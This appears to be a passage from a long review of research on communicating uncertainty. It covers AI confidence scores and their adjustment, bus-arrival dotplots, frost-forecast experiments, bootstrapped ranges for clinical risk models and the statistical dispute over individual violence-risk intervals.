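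In the first experiment, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a simulated AI's price range and could revise their estimates. One group learned that the ranges reflected data uncertainty, the other that they reflected knowledge uncertainty. The researchers measured reliance as

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate),

using the middle of the range as the AI's estimate. A person who goes from $300,000 to $370,000 after seeing a range centred on $400,000 has a weight of 0.7.

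People relied less on the AI's predictions when the ranges were wider, which was sensible because the simulated errors grew with the stated uncertainty. The source of the uncertainty made no significant difference. People also changed their estimates less when their first estimate was inside the AI's range. They may have read the range as confirming their guess, though a very wide range includes almost any guess.

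In the second experiment, another 80 people saw either a range alone or a range with separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the ratings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who saw the ratings, the weight fell from 0.88 when both ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. An exploratory analysis suggested that people rejected highly uncertain advice more often when they saw the ratings.

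In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. People relied on the AI less when a message said its prediction was uncertain than when there was no message. The drop was larger when the message attributed the uncertainty to randomness in the data than when it attributed it to gaps in the model's knowledge. The non-significant trend in Holstein and colleagues' first experiment went the other way. The two studies used different tasks and comparisons, so it isn't clear whether people treat the two messages differently.

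The main practical reason for separating the types of uncertainty is that people may be able to supply missing facts, but neither study tested this. Holstein and colleagues' participants could only move their estimate towards the AI's or leave it alone, and the total uncertainty may be all that matters for that choice.

### Pictures, explanations and pooled results

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer benefit from showing uncertainty. Its 445 participants predicted people's incomes, credit outcomes or school results from short descriptions. Some had no AI help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Those who saw the picture were more accurate than those who saw the prediction alone. In a second experiment with 600 people, accuracy did not differ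 meaningfully whether the picture showed a needle or a set of dots, or whether it gave a single value or a whole distribution.

The conditions were favourable, though, because participants found out after every decision whether they had been right, so they could learn how useful the pictures were. The researchers also knew the true outcomes and used them to check that the uncertainty estimates were good before showing the estimates to anyone. A lender can't make this check for an applicant whose loan has yet to be repaid.

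Verbal explanations seem to add less. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), neither of two kinds of explanation changed how confident people were in their decisions. The AI's certainty changed it by only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that adding explanations to AI advice brought only small gains. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

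Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice with no, moderate or high levels of information about its uncertainty. They concluded that a moderate amount supports appropriate reliance better than none or a high level.

There appears to be no recent pooled estimate of how much confidence scores improve laypeople's accuracy. The nearest evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 human–AI experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that neither confidence scores nor explanations were enough to reverse this, but argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic because researchers have paid too little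 attention to how people learn. Marusich and colleagues' experiments, which gave feedback after every trial, are consistent with that argument.

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies had individually found no effect. The result is relevant to developers who worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less, although the studies were not specifically about AI. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, concludes that confidence signals mainly affect when people rely on a system, rather than simply raising or lowering their trust in it. It also notes that all the studies it covers used simulated AI and none directly compared numbers with words.

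### Should developers adjust scores to suit their readers?

If people misread accurate scores, a developer could display inaccurate ones that lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks, including dating paintings and recognising sarcasm. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. People changed their response only about half the time after seeing it, so they missed much of its benefit. On the paintings, for example, the advice was right about 90% of the time but raised people's accuracy only from 64% to 76%.

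The researchers trained a model to predict how people respond to advice. They used it to choose two numbers, α and β, in a formula that exaggerates the AI's confidence without changing its answer. For confidence p in the chosen answer,

logit(displayed confidence) = α × logit(p) + β.

If both numbers were 1, the screen would show 60% as 80%, and 80% as 92%. In a test with British participants, 50 per task, the exaggerated scores raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for city photos. Accuracy also rose on nearly all the tasks among American participants.

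Li and colleagues, who also used city photos, found that an overconfident AI made people less accurate. This may be compatible with Vodrahalli and colleagues' result. In their version, the advice was right 87% of the time and people alone were right 71% of the time, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more would help. Li and colleagues' AI was only five percentage points more accurate than people alone, so people had much less to gain from following it more often.

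Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, based their adjustment on prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people treat risks. According to the theory, people act as if a probability p were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 0.71, as estimated from an earlier survey of Americans, people treat a 90% probability like 79% and a 10% probability like 17%. A system would have to display about 97% to make people act as if the probability were 90%.

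Nizri and colleagues tested how people use confidence scores, with 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain and 175 playing loan officers. Calibrating the model hardly affected how closely people's decisions followed its predictions. Calibrating it and then adjusting the scores made people follow the predictions more closely, although they didn't report trusting the model more. But the study measured the correlation between decisions and predictions, not whether the decisions were better.

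The argument for adjusting scores is that a score matters only for its effect on the reader. If people treat a true 90% like 79%, a false score may leave them with a more accurate belief than the true one would. This argument is serious when the AI is much better than its users and everyone wants the same outcome.

The case for adjusting the displayed probability is weaker when people have different stakes or want to use the number for something else. Under the prospect-theory formula, a 10% risk of cancer would appear as about 5%. A patient with an ovarian tumour who knew about the 10% threshold for advanced surgery would wrongly conclude that she was well below it. The adjustment is also designed for an average reader, so it misleads anyone who already takes probabilities at face value. A loan applicant who contested a refusal would be arguing about a number that wasn't the model's real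 estimate.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it isn't ready for practical use. Fregosi and colleagues warn that distorted confidence could make people follow wrong advice and reject right advice in high-stakes decisions. Li and colleagues add that a self-interested company could use adjusted scores to steer people into choices that harm them. Disclosing the adjustment might solve the ethical problem but remove the benefit, since people in Li and colleagues' second experiment relied less on an AI once they knew it was overconfident. For people deciding about their own health or money, an accurate score with a better explanation seems preferable.

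Scores can also influence how people judge their own abilities. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's average confidence and stayed there. This made calibration worse for the majority, who were already overconfident.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) suggests that cautious scores could have the opposite effect. In this experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of their estimates were either at most 10% or at least 90%. They then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate. One group saw calibrated probabilities, one saw only the AI's answers, and one saw probabilities that were too cautious for the AI's accuracy.

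When participants later worked without the AI, calibration improved only among those who had seen the cautious probabilities. Their calibration error, where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in all three groups, so people who saw the cautious scores learned to be less certain but did not become noticeably better than the others at recognising cancer cells.

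## Bus arrivals and weather forecasts: probabilities that people use repeatedly

Bus riders and people who check the weather forecast see many predictions and soon learn whether each one was right. Experiments with such forecasts provide the strongest evidence that laypeople can act on uncertainty about a particular event. In one experiment, people with the best display made choices worth 97% of the maximum payoff. But people also misread rain probabilities, and some ways of showing uncertainty hardly helped them.

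### How to read a quantile dotplot

A bus app might predict that a bus will come in 11 minutes, when it could easily come in 8 or 14. In *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) designed a display called a quantile dotplot to show this uncertainty. Each dot marks a possible arrival time and stands for an equal share of the probability, so with 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. On a phone the dots form columns above a timeline, but a table can hold the same information. The arrival times here are invented.

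| Minutes from now | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | ● | ● | ●● | ●●● | ●●●● | ●●● | ●● | ●● | ● | ● |

*Quantile Dot Plot Example*, from the makers of the charting tool Vega, explains how to choose when to be at a bus stop using a plot of 20 dots, each marking an equally likely arrival time. Four of the dots are at 9 minutes or earlier, so there is a 20% chance that the bus will come by then. Someone willing to miss the bus 2 times in 20 counts two dots from the left, at minutes 6 and 8, and can arrive as late as the next dot, at minute 9. Someone with an important meeting should be there by minute 6. Even then there is a small chance of missing the bus, which is too small for 20 dots to show.

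The blog post *Subtleties of discretized density plots* describes judging areas under a curve as error-prone, and dots let people count instead. Kay and colleagues tested this with 541 people, 90% of whom already used the bus app OneBusAway. Participants estimated probabilities, such as the chance that a bus would arrive within 10 minutes, from 20 dots, 100 dots, 50 stripes or a smooth curve. For a true probability of 50%, their estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 20 dots and 13 with the curve. The estimates were slightly too high on average with every display. A hundred dots worked no better than the curve, perhaps because people didn't want to count that many.

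### Choosing when to leave for the bus

People can estimate a probability correctly and still make a poor decision. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, therefore paid people according to their choices. The 408 participants decided up to 40 times when to go to a bus stop, earning or losing coins that determined a small cash bonus. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for each minute of television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. After each decision, the software drew an arrival time at random from the predicted distribution and showed participants whether they had caught the bus.

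In the 20-dot example, if the following bus comes at minute 35, the rider's best choice is to arrive at minute 8. Each minute a rider delays going to the stop gains 22 coins, 8 from television and 14 from less waiting. A rider who misses a bus at minute 6 has to catch one 29 minutes later. Each of those minutes costs 28 coins in extra waiting and lost brunch, or 812 coins in total, so a 1 in 20 chance of missing that bus costs about 41 coins on average. Arriving at minute 8 instead of minute 6 gains 44 coins, slightly more than the risk costs. Arriving at minute 9 gains only another 22 coins and adds a 1 in 20 chance of missing a bus at minute 8, which costs about 38 coins on average.

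Participants didn't have to do this arithmetic, and could learn from the results of earlier choices. By the last round, people who saw 50 dots made choices with an expected payoff of 97% of the best possible (95% interval 95% to 98%). People who saw only a single arrival time reached about 92%, a difference of five percentage points (95% interval 2 to 8), so the dots removed more than half of the loss. The dots also made very bad choices rarer.

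Fernandes and colleagues compared ten displays. Twenty dots did almost as well as 50, and so did a curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment. A plot with 50% and 95% ranges was among the weaker displays, so websites that show house prices as ranges may be using a less effective format.

How well text worked depended on the percentage it used. Messages that gave a time and a 60% or 99% chance of the bus arriving then or later worked nearly as well as a dotplot with 20 dots. Messages that used 85% worked little better than messages with no uncertainty information. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may treat 85% as almost certain. They also point out that no single percentage suits every situation, so 99% might do badly with other payoffs. A rider with a dotplot can choose a different level of risk for a casual lunch than for a job interview.

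### Salting roads before a frost

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation supervised by the psychologist Susan Joslyn, reports similar experiments with frost forecasts. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $6,000 penalty. The students saw the actual temperature after each decision and could win a few real dollars.

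The best rule is to salt when the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17%. At 20%, not salting costs an average of 0.2 × $6,000 = $1,200, which is more than the salt costs. All participants saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100, while others saw advice based on the best rule. The table covers people who started with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts.

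| Added to the temperature | Average loss per night compared with the best choices | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Salted when the risk was too low (10% to 16%) | Failed to salt when the risk was high enough (17% to 23%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

People who saw the chance of freezing lost about a third less than people who saw only a temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. But they were still too willing to risk not salting. Those who saw a percentage failed to salt on 65% of the nights when the risk was only just high enough to justify salting. Only two of the 155 people who saw numbers described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. The few people in the percentage group who reported a cut-off for salting gave about 31% on average,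 almost twice the best cut-off.

People given advice didn't make significantly better decisions than people given only the temperature, although following the advice would have given the best results in the long run. One likely reason is false alarms. In the more accurate set of forecasts, the system recommended salting on 42 of 60 nights, but the temperature fell below freezing on only 17 of those. On average, people followed the advice for three nights before abandoning it. LeClerc then explained the calculation to one new group and the long-run benefit to another, but neither explanation improved decisions or trust.

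Adding a percentage to the advice worked better. In a further experiment, where the penalty was $5,000 and it was best to salt above a 20% risk, the percentage reduced the average loss from about $130 to $71 a night and made people follow the advice more often. Reducing false alarms by recommending salt only above a 30% risk had no significant effect. The percentage may have helped people see that a mild night after a warning was to be expected sometimes and didn't mean the advice was a mistake.

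LeClerc also tested the effect of less accurate forecasts. For half the nights, the average temperature error was 6.5°F instead of 3.3°F, while the chances of freezing remained calibrated. Among people who began with the accurate forecasts, the average loss rose from $91 to $355 with percentages and from $140 to $521 with temperatures alone.

Numbers therefore limited the damage to decisions, but the evidence on trust is weaker. Trust fell in every group, and the fall wasn't significantly smaller among people who saw numbers, although LeClerc describes uncertainty estimates as a kind of insulation against distrust. People who saw numbers trusted the forecasts more at the end only because they had trusted them more from the start. For people who began with the inaccurate forecasts, the numbers didn't significantly improve decisions or trust, and their decisions remained worse than other people's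 even after the forecasts improved.

### Misreading rain probabilities and ranges

People may use a probability often without knowing what it means. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), the survey that Dawid discusses, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people whether such a forecast means rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region. About two thirds of New Yorkers correctly chose days. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was time. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), Joslyn reports that many people mistake the chance of rain for the share of the area or time that will have rain.

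People who had lived with rain probabilities for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct meaning (a correlation of 0.2). Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that forecasters state which cases the percentage refers to and explain that it doesn't describe how long, where or how much it will rain.

The misunderstanding had little effect on a simple decision. On average, people who understood the forecast correctly said they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand if the chance of rain was at least 56%. The threshold was 54% for those who chose the time interpretation and 51% for those who chose the region interpretation. A person can decide sensibly about an umbrella just by knowing that a higher number means a greater need for one.

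A misreading can also change what a person expects to happen. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients have such problems, and patients seemed less anxious when it was explained that way.

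People make different mistakes with ranges. Joslyn gives the example of a forecast high of 53°F that could be anywhere from 49°F to 56°F. Fernandes and colleagues warn that people may mistake the lower end of such a range for the night's low temperature. They suggest that people may make this error less often with text than with pictures.

People can also mistake the ends of a range for firm limits. In the 20-dot example, a range of 8 to 16 minutes contains 18 of the 20 dots, so it has 90% coverage. A rider who thinks the bus can't come before minute 8 will miss it one time in 20. The dotplot shows this early bus, but the range leaves it out.

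### Why these forecasts worked

Participants in the bus and frost experiments got immediate feedback, knew the consequences of their mistakes, made many similar decisions and saw calibrated probabilities. A homeowner or patient may have none of these advantages, so it matters which ones people need to use probabilities well.

Feedback improved people's choices only when the display was suitable. Everyone in the bus experiment got the same feedback, but choices improved by about five percentage points over the experiment with the best displays and hardly at all with the 85% messages or a single arrival time. People may need feedback more for deciding how to act on a probability than for reading it. Kay and colleagues' participants read the dots well after a short tutorial, without learning how any bus trip turned out, but most of them were experienced users of the app.

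Even knowing the costs, almost nobody in the frost experiment worked out the right cut-off. Fernandes and colleagues based their payoffs on a survey of ten bus riders and gave everyone in a scenario the same ones. Real riders' payoffs change from day to day, and a home seller may not know what a mistake would cost. The developer therefore can't know how much risk each person should accept, which makes it more useful to show the whole distribution.

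The effects of repetition and feedback are harder to separate, because participants had both. A person who makes one big decision can't adjust after a mistake or offset a bad result with later decisions. LeClerc cites Hurricane Ike in 2008, when 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders. This resembles the students' neglect of advice, but the residents may have had other reasons to stay, and the example doesn't show how they would have used a probability. The frost results suggest that a low percentage can make people ignore a risk that deserves action.

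Li and colleagues' photo experiment showed that calibration matters, but it isn't sufficient. The students who started with inaccurate frost forecasts gained no significant benefit from calibrated percentages, which were also less informative because they were closer to 50%.

More than one study supports the main finding. LeClerc adapted the frost task from *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, by Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, and cites it as earlier evidence that uncertainty estimates improve decisions. But LeClerc's participants were psychology students averaging about 19 years old. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, another dissertation supervised by Joslyn, Grounds (2016) notes that it is unclear whether everyone can benefit equally from probabilistic forecasts.

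Both teams of bus researchers called for trials with riders in everyday life, but nobody seems to have published one that measures whether dotplots help people catch their buses. Such a trial would also show whether riders want the extra information. Most of Kay and colleagues' participants liked the idea, but five feared it would make them responsible for wrong decisions. One preferred a simple prediction because you "can just blame the app" after missing a bus.

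## Medical risk estimates: uncertainty about one patient's probability

A patient told "your ten-year risk is 12%" may have to wait a decade to find out whether the prediction was right. In England, general practitioners estimate the risk of heart disease and strokes with QRISK, a series of models that use patients' records. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019) examined these models. At the time, national guidance made patients eligible for statins, which lower cholesterol, at a risk of 10%, so a patient at 12% would qualify by only two percentage points.

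The 12% already expresses the aleatoric uncertainty. Among 100 people with the same recorded characteristics, about 12 will become ill within ten years, and the model can't predict whether the patient will be one of them. But 12% may also be the wrong figure for such people. The developers fitted the model to data from a limited number of patients, and they could have chosen other risk factors or methods. A range around the probability, such as "12%, between 7% and 20%", expresses some of this epistemic uncertainty.

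### Computing a range around 12%

Most clinical models give only a single figure. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, a paper in the BMJ, argue that developers should also work out how uncertain it is. One method, bootstrapping, works with any kind of model:

1. Draw patients at random from the original study until the new sample is as large as the old one. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
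2. Build the model again from scratch on the new sample, including any step that selects risk factors.
3. Use the new model to estimate this patient's risk.
4. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the estimates.

The remaining estimates form a 95% range. Riley and colleagues applied the method to two models that predict the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. One was trained on 40,830 patients and the other on a random 500 of them. The model trained on 500 patients estimated one patient's risk at 24%, with a range from about 8% to 58%, which is too wide to guide treatment.

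Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, allows a shortcut. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives the formula, which uses the same logit scale as the adjusted confidence scores described earlier:

95% range = logit(p) ± 1.96 × standard error, converted back into probabilities.

The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. The logit of 12% is −1.99. With a standard error of 0.3, the range runs from −2.58 to −1.40, which converts to probabilities of 7% to 20%.

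A patient may find it easier to understand how many similar people the estimate rests on. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, turn the standard error into such a number. They ask how many patients with exactly the same characteristics a researcher would have to observe to get an equally precise figure. For logistic regression, the answer is approximately

effective sample size = 1 / (standard error² × p × (1 − p)).

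For the patient with an estimated risk of 12%, this is 1 / (0.09 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 105 people, though the study behind the model may have included many thousands.

The gap between the total sample size and the effective sample size is largest for unusual patients. Thomassen and colleagues analysed 1,214 heart attack patients, of whom only 28 had arrived at hospital in shock. In a linear model with age and shock as predictors, the effective sample size for the patients in shock was between 25 and 28. In a logistic model, it was between 22 and 56. Leaving shock out of the model would have made the estimates for these patients look far more certain, because the model would have treated them like everyone else of the same age.

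In logistic regression, the measure grows very large when the predicted risk is close to 0% or 100%. For some young patients with a very low risk of death, it exceeded the study's actual sample size of 1,214. It also assumes that the model is correct. *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk*, a news report on a 2025 paper by Thomassen and others, describes an extension to machine learning, but notes that bootstrapping has no formal guarantee for many such models.

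### When the treatment threshold is inside the range

The range from 7% to 20% includes the 10% threshold for statins. On the logit scale, about a quarter of the distribution behind that range is below 10%. The model can still help a doctor, because the best choice for now depends on the average of the plausible risks. The range helps the doctor decide whether to find out more before treating.

If only two figures are plausible for the patient, with a 60% chance that the right one is 16% and a 40% chance that it is 6%, the average is 12%. As with ADNEX, a 10% threshold means that one missed case is as bad as nine unnecessary treatments. If 100 such patients are treated, 12 would otherwise have become ill, and catching those cases is worth 12 × 9 = 108 unnecessary treatments. The other 88 patients are treated unnecessarily, so the net benefit is 108 − 88 = 20.

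If a further test could show which figure was right for each patient, the doctor would treat only the 60 or so patients at 16%. Treating the roughly 9.6 of them who would become ill would be worth 86.4, and the other 50.4 would take the drug unnecessarily, so the net benefit would rise from 20 to 36. The test would therefore be worth as much as avoiding 16 unnecessary treatments per 100 patients. It would be worth nothing if every patient's risk were already known to be exactly 12%.

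Accounting for uncertainty can also change the estimate itself. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk were at least 5%. The ordinary model equation gave him a risk of 5.1%, but the average across the bootstrapped models was 4.7%, so he would decline the biopsy. The calculation can therefore change a decision, but this man would lose little by choosing wrongly because both estimates are close to 5%, where he considers the two options equally good.

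Two people may also respond differently to the same range. In another example from Riley and colleagues, the estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with a range from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old man with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old, who has more to gain from early treatment, might ask for more tests.

### Uncertainty that the range leaves out

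Bootstrapping shows what would happen if the same researchers used the same method on another sample from the same population. It leaves out the effect of choosing another method or another hospital.

In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured that effect for ovarian tumours, the condition for which doctors use ADNEX. They tested every combination of 33 ways of building a model, six ways of defining measurements and handling missing data, and training data from one of three hospitals. For each combination, they trained a model on each of 100 random samples. The resulting 59,400 models each estimated the risk for the same 100 patients.

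When only the sample varied, the 95% range of estimates for a patient was 22 percentage points wide on average with 400 training patients, and 4 points wide with 10,000. When the methods, measurements and hospitals varied too, the range was still 39 points wide with 10,000 training patients, and for one patient it was 99 points wide. At the 10% threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about surgery, compared with 1% when only the sample varied.

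These models performed well on average, with a mean AUROC of at least 0.92, so the usual tests wouldn't have revealed the disagreement. The 39-point range isn't a 95% interval for the true risk. The calculation gives every combination equal weight, while a specialist would trust some more than others. The larger training samples were also synthetic, generated from real patients' data. On the other hand, all the models used the same six predictors, and varying those could have widened the range.

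*Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores* found that cardiovascular models developed on 10,000 people or fewer gave very unstable risk estimates for individuals, and that doctors use several models developed on samples that small. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, a 2026 paper, reports that with 456 patients, the uncertainty ranges for some individuals' risks ran from about 0% to 100%, even though the models' calibration looked fairly stable.

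QRISK doesn't have this problem, because it was built from the records of millions of people. Pate and colleagues rebuilt it using more than 3.8 million patients' records. For women with a risk between 12% and 13%, the ordinary 95% range was on average only 12.1% to 12.9%. The researchers then added further risk factors, the calendar year and the region, and replaced average values for missing measurements with individual estimates. *Do population-level risk prediction models … reliably predict individual risks?* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2019) instead accounted for unexplained differences between 392 general practices.

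| Patients | Original risk | What the new model took into account | Middle 95% of new risks | Moved below the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 12% to 13% | Extra risk factors, year, region and missing measurements | 5.8% to 22.5% | 32% |
| Men | 12% to 13% | The same | 6.4% to 20.5% | 33% |
| Women and men | 11.5% to 12.5% | Differences between practices | 9.2% to 15.8% | 9% |

The ranges in the table cover many patients who had about the same original risk, so they aren't intervals for one person. They show how much a patient's risk estimate can depend on decisions the patient never sees. The old and new models were almost equally good at ranking patients by risk, so the standard measure of discrimination gives little reason to prefer either.

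The calendar year made the biggest difference in Pate and colleagues' models. New cases of cardiovascular disease were falling by about 4% a year. At that rate, a 12% risk would fall to about 8% in a decade. A model trained on old records that didn't account for this trend could therefore put today's patients on the wrong side of the threshold, even with a very narrow range around its estimate. Pate and colleagues caution that changes in how doctors used the database may explain part of the trend.

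Testing a model on new patients can reveal such errors. Riley and colleagues show results for a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among women whose predicted risk was 20%, the actual risk was estimated from the new data to be between about 25% and 45%. Chance could have contributed, but the model may not have suited the new population.

### The dispute over violence-risk scores

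Some researchers have argued that any range for one person's probability must be so wide that the estimate is useless. The argument arose over instruments that estimate how likely a violent offender is to commit another violent act. Courts can consider such estimates when they decide on bail, parole or preventive detention, so the affected person can't simply reject them. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, point out that people use these instruments to make "life-and-death decisions about individuals", and ask how precise the instruments are in individual cases.

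*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) examines the three researchers' answer. One instrument, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts offenders into nine categories. Of the 116 offenders in the fifth category, 35% committed another violent act. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate an interval around a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 27% to 44% for the category. To get an interval for one offender, the three researchers replaced the 116 in the formula with 1. This gave an interval of 3% to 91%, and they concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

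The same calculation would give the patient at 12% an interval from 0% to 84%, however many millions of people QRISK had learned from.

Imrey and Dawid show why this is wrong. The sample size in Wilson's formula is the number of people whose outcomes produced the estimate, which was 116. In a sample of one person, the observed rate could only be 0% or 100%, never 35%. The formula is also inaccurate for very small samples. If the true risk is 20%, its "95%" interval from a single person contains that risk only 80% of the time. Changing the sample size also can't turn an interval for a category's average risk into an interval for one member's risk.

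The 35% already expresses the uncertainty about whether a particular man will reoffend, just as 12% does for the patient, so that uncertainty doesn't justify the wide interval. Putting a range around the outcome itself doesn't help either. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so a range that must contain it 95% of the time has to include both whenever the risk is between 5% and 95%. The range would therefore be the same for people with a 10% risk and people with a 90% risk, even though a test that separated those two groups would be extremely valuable.

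In later work, Cooke and Michie borrowed a formula for prediction intervals from linear regression, which predicts measurements such as weight. The formula bases the interval on the typical size of prediction errors, such as a person weighing five kilograms more than predicted. A single yes-or-no outcome provides no observed probability to compare with the predicted one, so this kind of error can't be measured. Imrey and Dawid call borrowing the formula the same kind of mistake as using Wilson's formula for one person.

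Cooke and Michie also objected that an offender's score can vary between assessments, which could change his category. Imrey and Dawid reply that the data behind each category's reoffending rate already include such variation. This supports the rate as an average, but an offender whose score contains a mistake still has good reason to ask for a correction.

The original objection still partly holds, because members of a category may have different risks and the usual data can't show how much they differ. In one imaginary population, every offender has a 60% risk of reoffending, while in another, 60% are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. If a researcher picks two people at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that only one does and a 16% chance that neither does. Picking more people doesn't help distinguish the populations if the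 researcher observes each person only once.

Repeated observations would reveal the difference, because people in the second population would behave the same way every time. Doctors can therefore use a person's history to learn about their individual risk of migraines or epileptic seizures, but not of a first heart attack. Imrey and Dawid distinguish a truly individual risk from an "individualized" one, which is the average for people with the same recorded characteristics. A range of 7% to 20% around the patient's 12% can express uncertainty about that average, and more data can narrow it. The range doesn't show how much people with the same records differ from each other.

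### How people respond to ranges

Risk researchers often call epistemic uncertainty "ambiguity", and many people dislike it. When they learn that a probability is uncertain, this ambiguity aversion can lead them to put off a decision or worry more.

The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups that Paul Han and others held with 48 American adults. Most participants worried more about a risk of colon cancer "between 5% and 13%" than about a risk of 9%, although some felt the opposite or didn't care. In a follow-up experiment, a range in text increased worry and perceived risk, while a range on a bar graph reduced both. Another experiment compared text alone with text plus a graph and found no significant difference.

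*Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates* (Han, Klein and colleagues, 2011) concludes that the extra worry is consistent with ambiguity aversion and depends on the format and on personality. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for European food safety experts, adds that the worry was greater among less optimistic people.

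The experiments gave these ranges without a central estimate, so people may have focused on the 13%. Saying "about 9%, and probably between 5% and 13%" might worry them less. The experiments also measured worry and perceived risk, which don't show whether people made better decisions. More worry would be reasonable if the earlier figure had made someone too confident, but not if they mistook the top of the range for the most likely value.

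Thomassen and colleagues note that researchers recommend stating a risk as a number of people out of a fixed total, preferably with a picture. For example, an icon array can show a 12% risk as 100 small figures, 12 of them coloured. Icon arrays and bar charts can improve understanding, especially among people who have little skill with numbers, although some people also struggle to read graphs.

An ordinary icon array shows that the outcome is uncertain but not whether 12 is the right number of figures to colour. Designers have tried scattering the coloured figures among the others to emphasise that chance decides who becomes ill. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of patient decision aids, reports that such displays had no significant effect on how large people thought the risk was. An experiment in *Representing randomness in the communication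 of individualized cancer risk estimates* (Han, Klein and colleagues, 2012) found that showing randomness made people feel less certain about their risk, and that a moving display had the largest effect. The formats differed significantly only for people who weren't very optimistic.

Stating uncertainty could also reduce trust. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on worry, because the pooled analysis by Dries and colleagues found no overall effect on trust in the source. But trust in the source is different from trust in the figure. A patient who learns that a 12% risk could be anything from 7% to 20% should rely on the 12% less, but can still trust the doctor who gave the range.

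### Whether to tell the patient

Opponents of showing ranges argue that a single probability is hard enough to explain. A doctor who says that 12 in 100 similar people will become ill has already told the patient that the future is uncertain, and a range around the 12 may only confuse the patient. Thomassen and colleagues cite research in which confidence intervals had little effect on how people saw their risk but worried them more. The international standards for patient decision aids also advise caution, because this kind of uncertainty may be upsetting and hard to understand.

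Riley and colleagues reply that patients sometimes ask how sure the doctor is, and that doctors need an answer ready. A narrow range from a well-calibrated model may reassure the patient. If the range is very wide, the doctor and patient may decide together to ignore the model and look for better evidence. Ranges can also expose unequal treatment. Riley and colleagues describe a study in which predictions of whether cancer patients would need urgent care after starting chemotherapy were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups.

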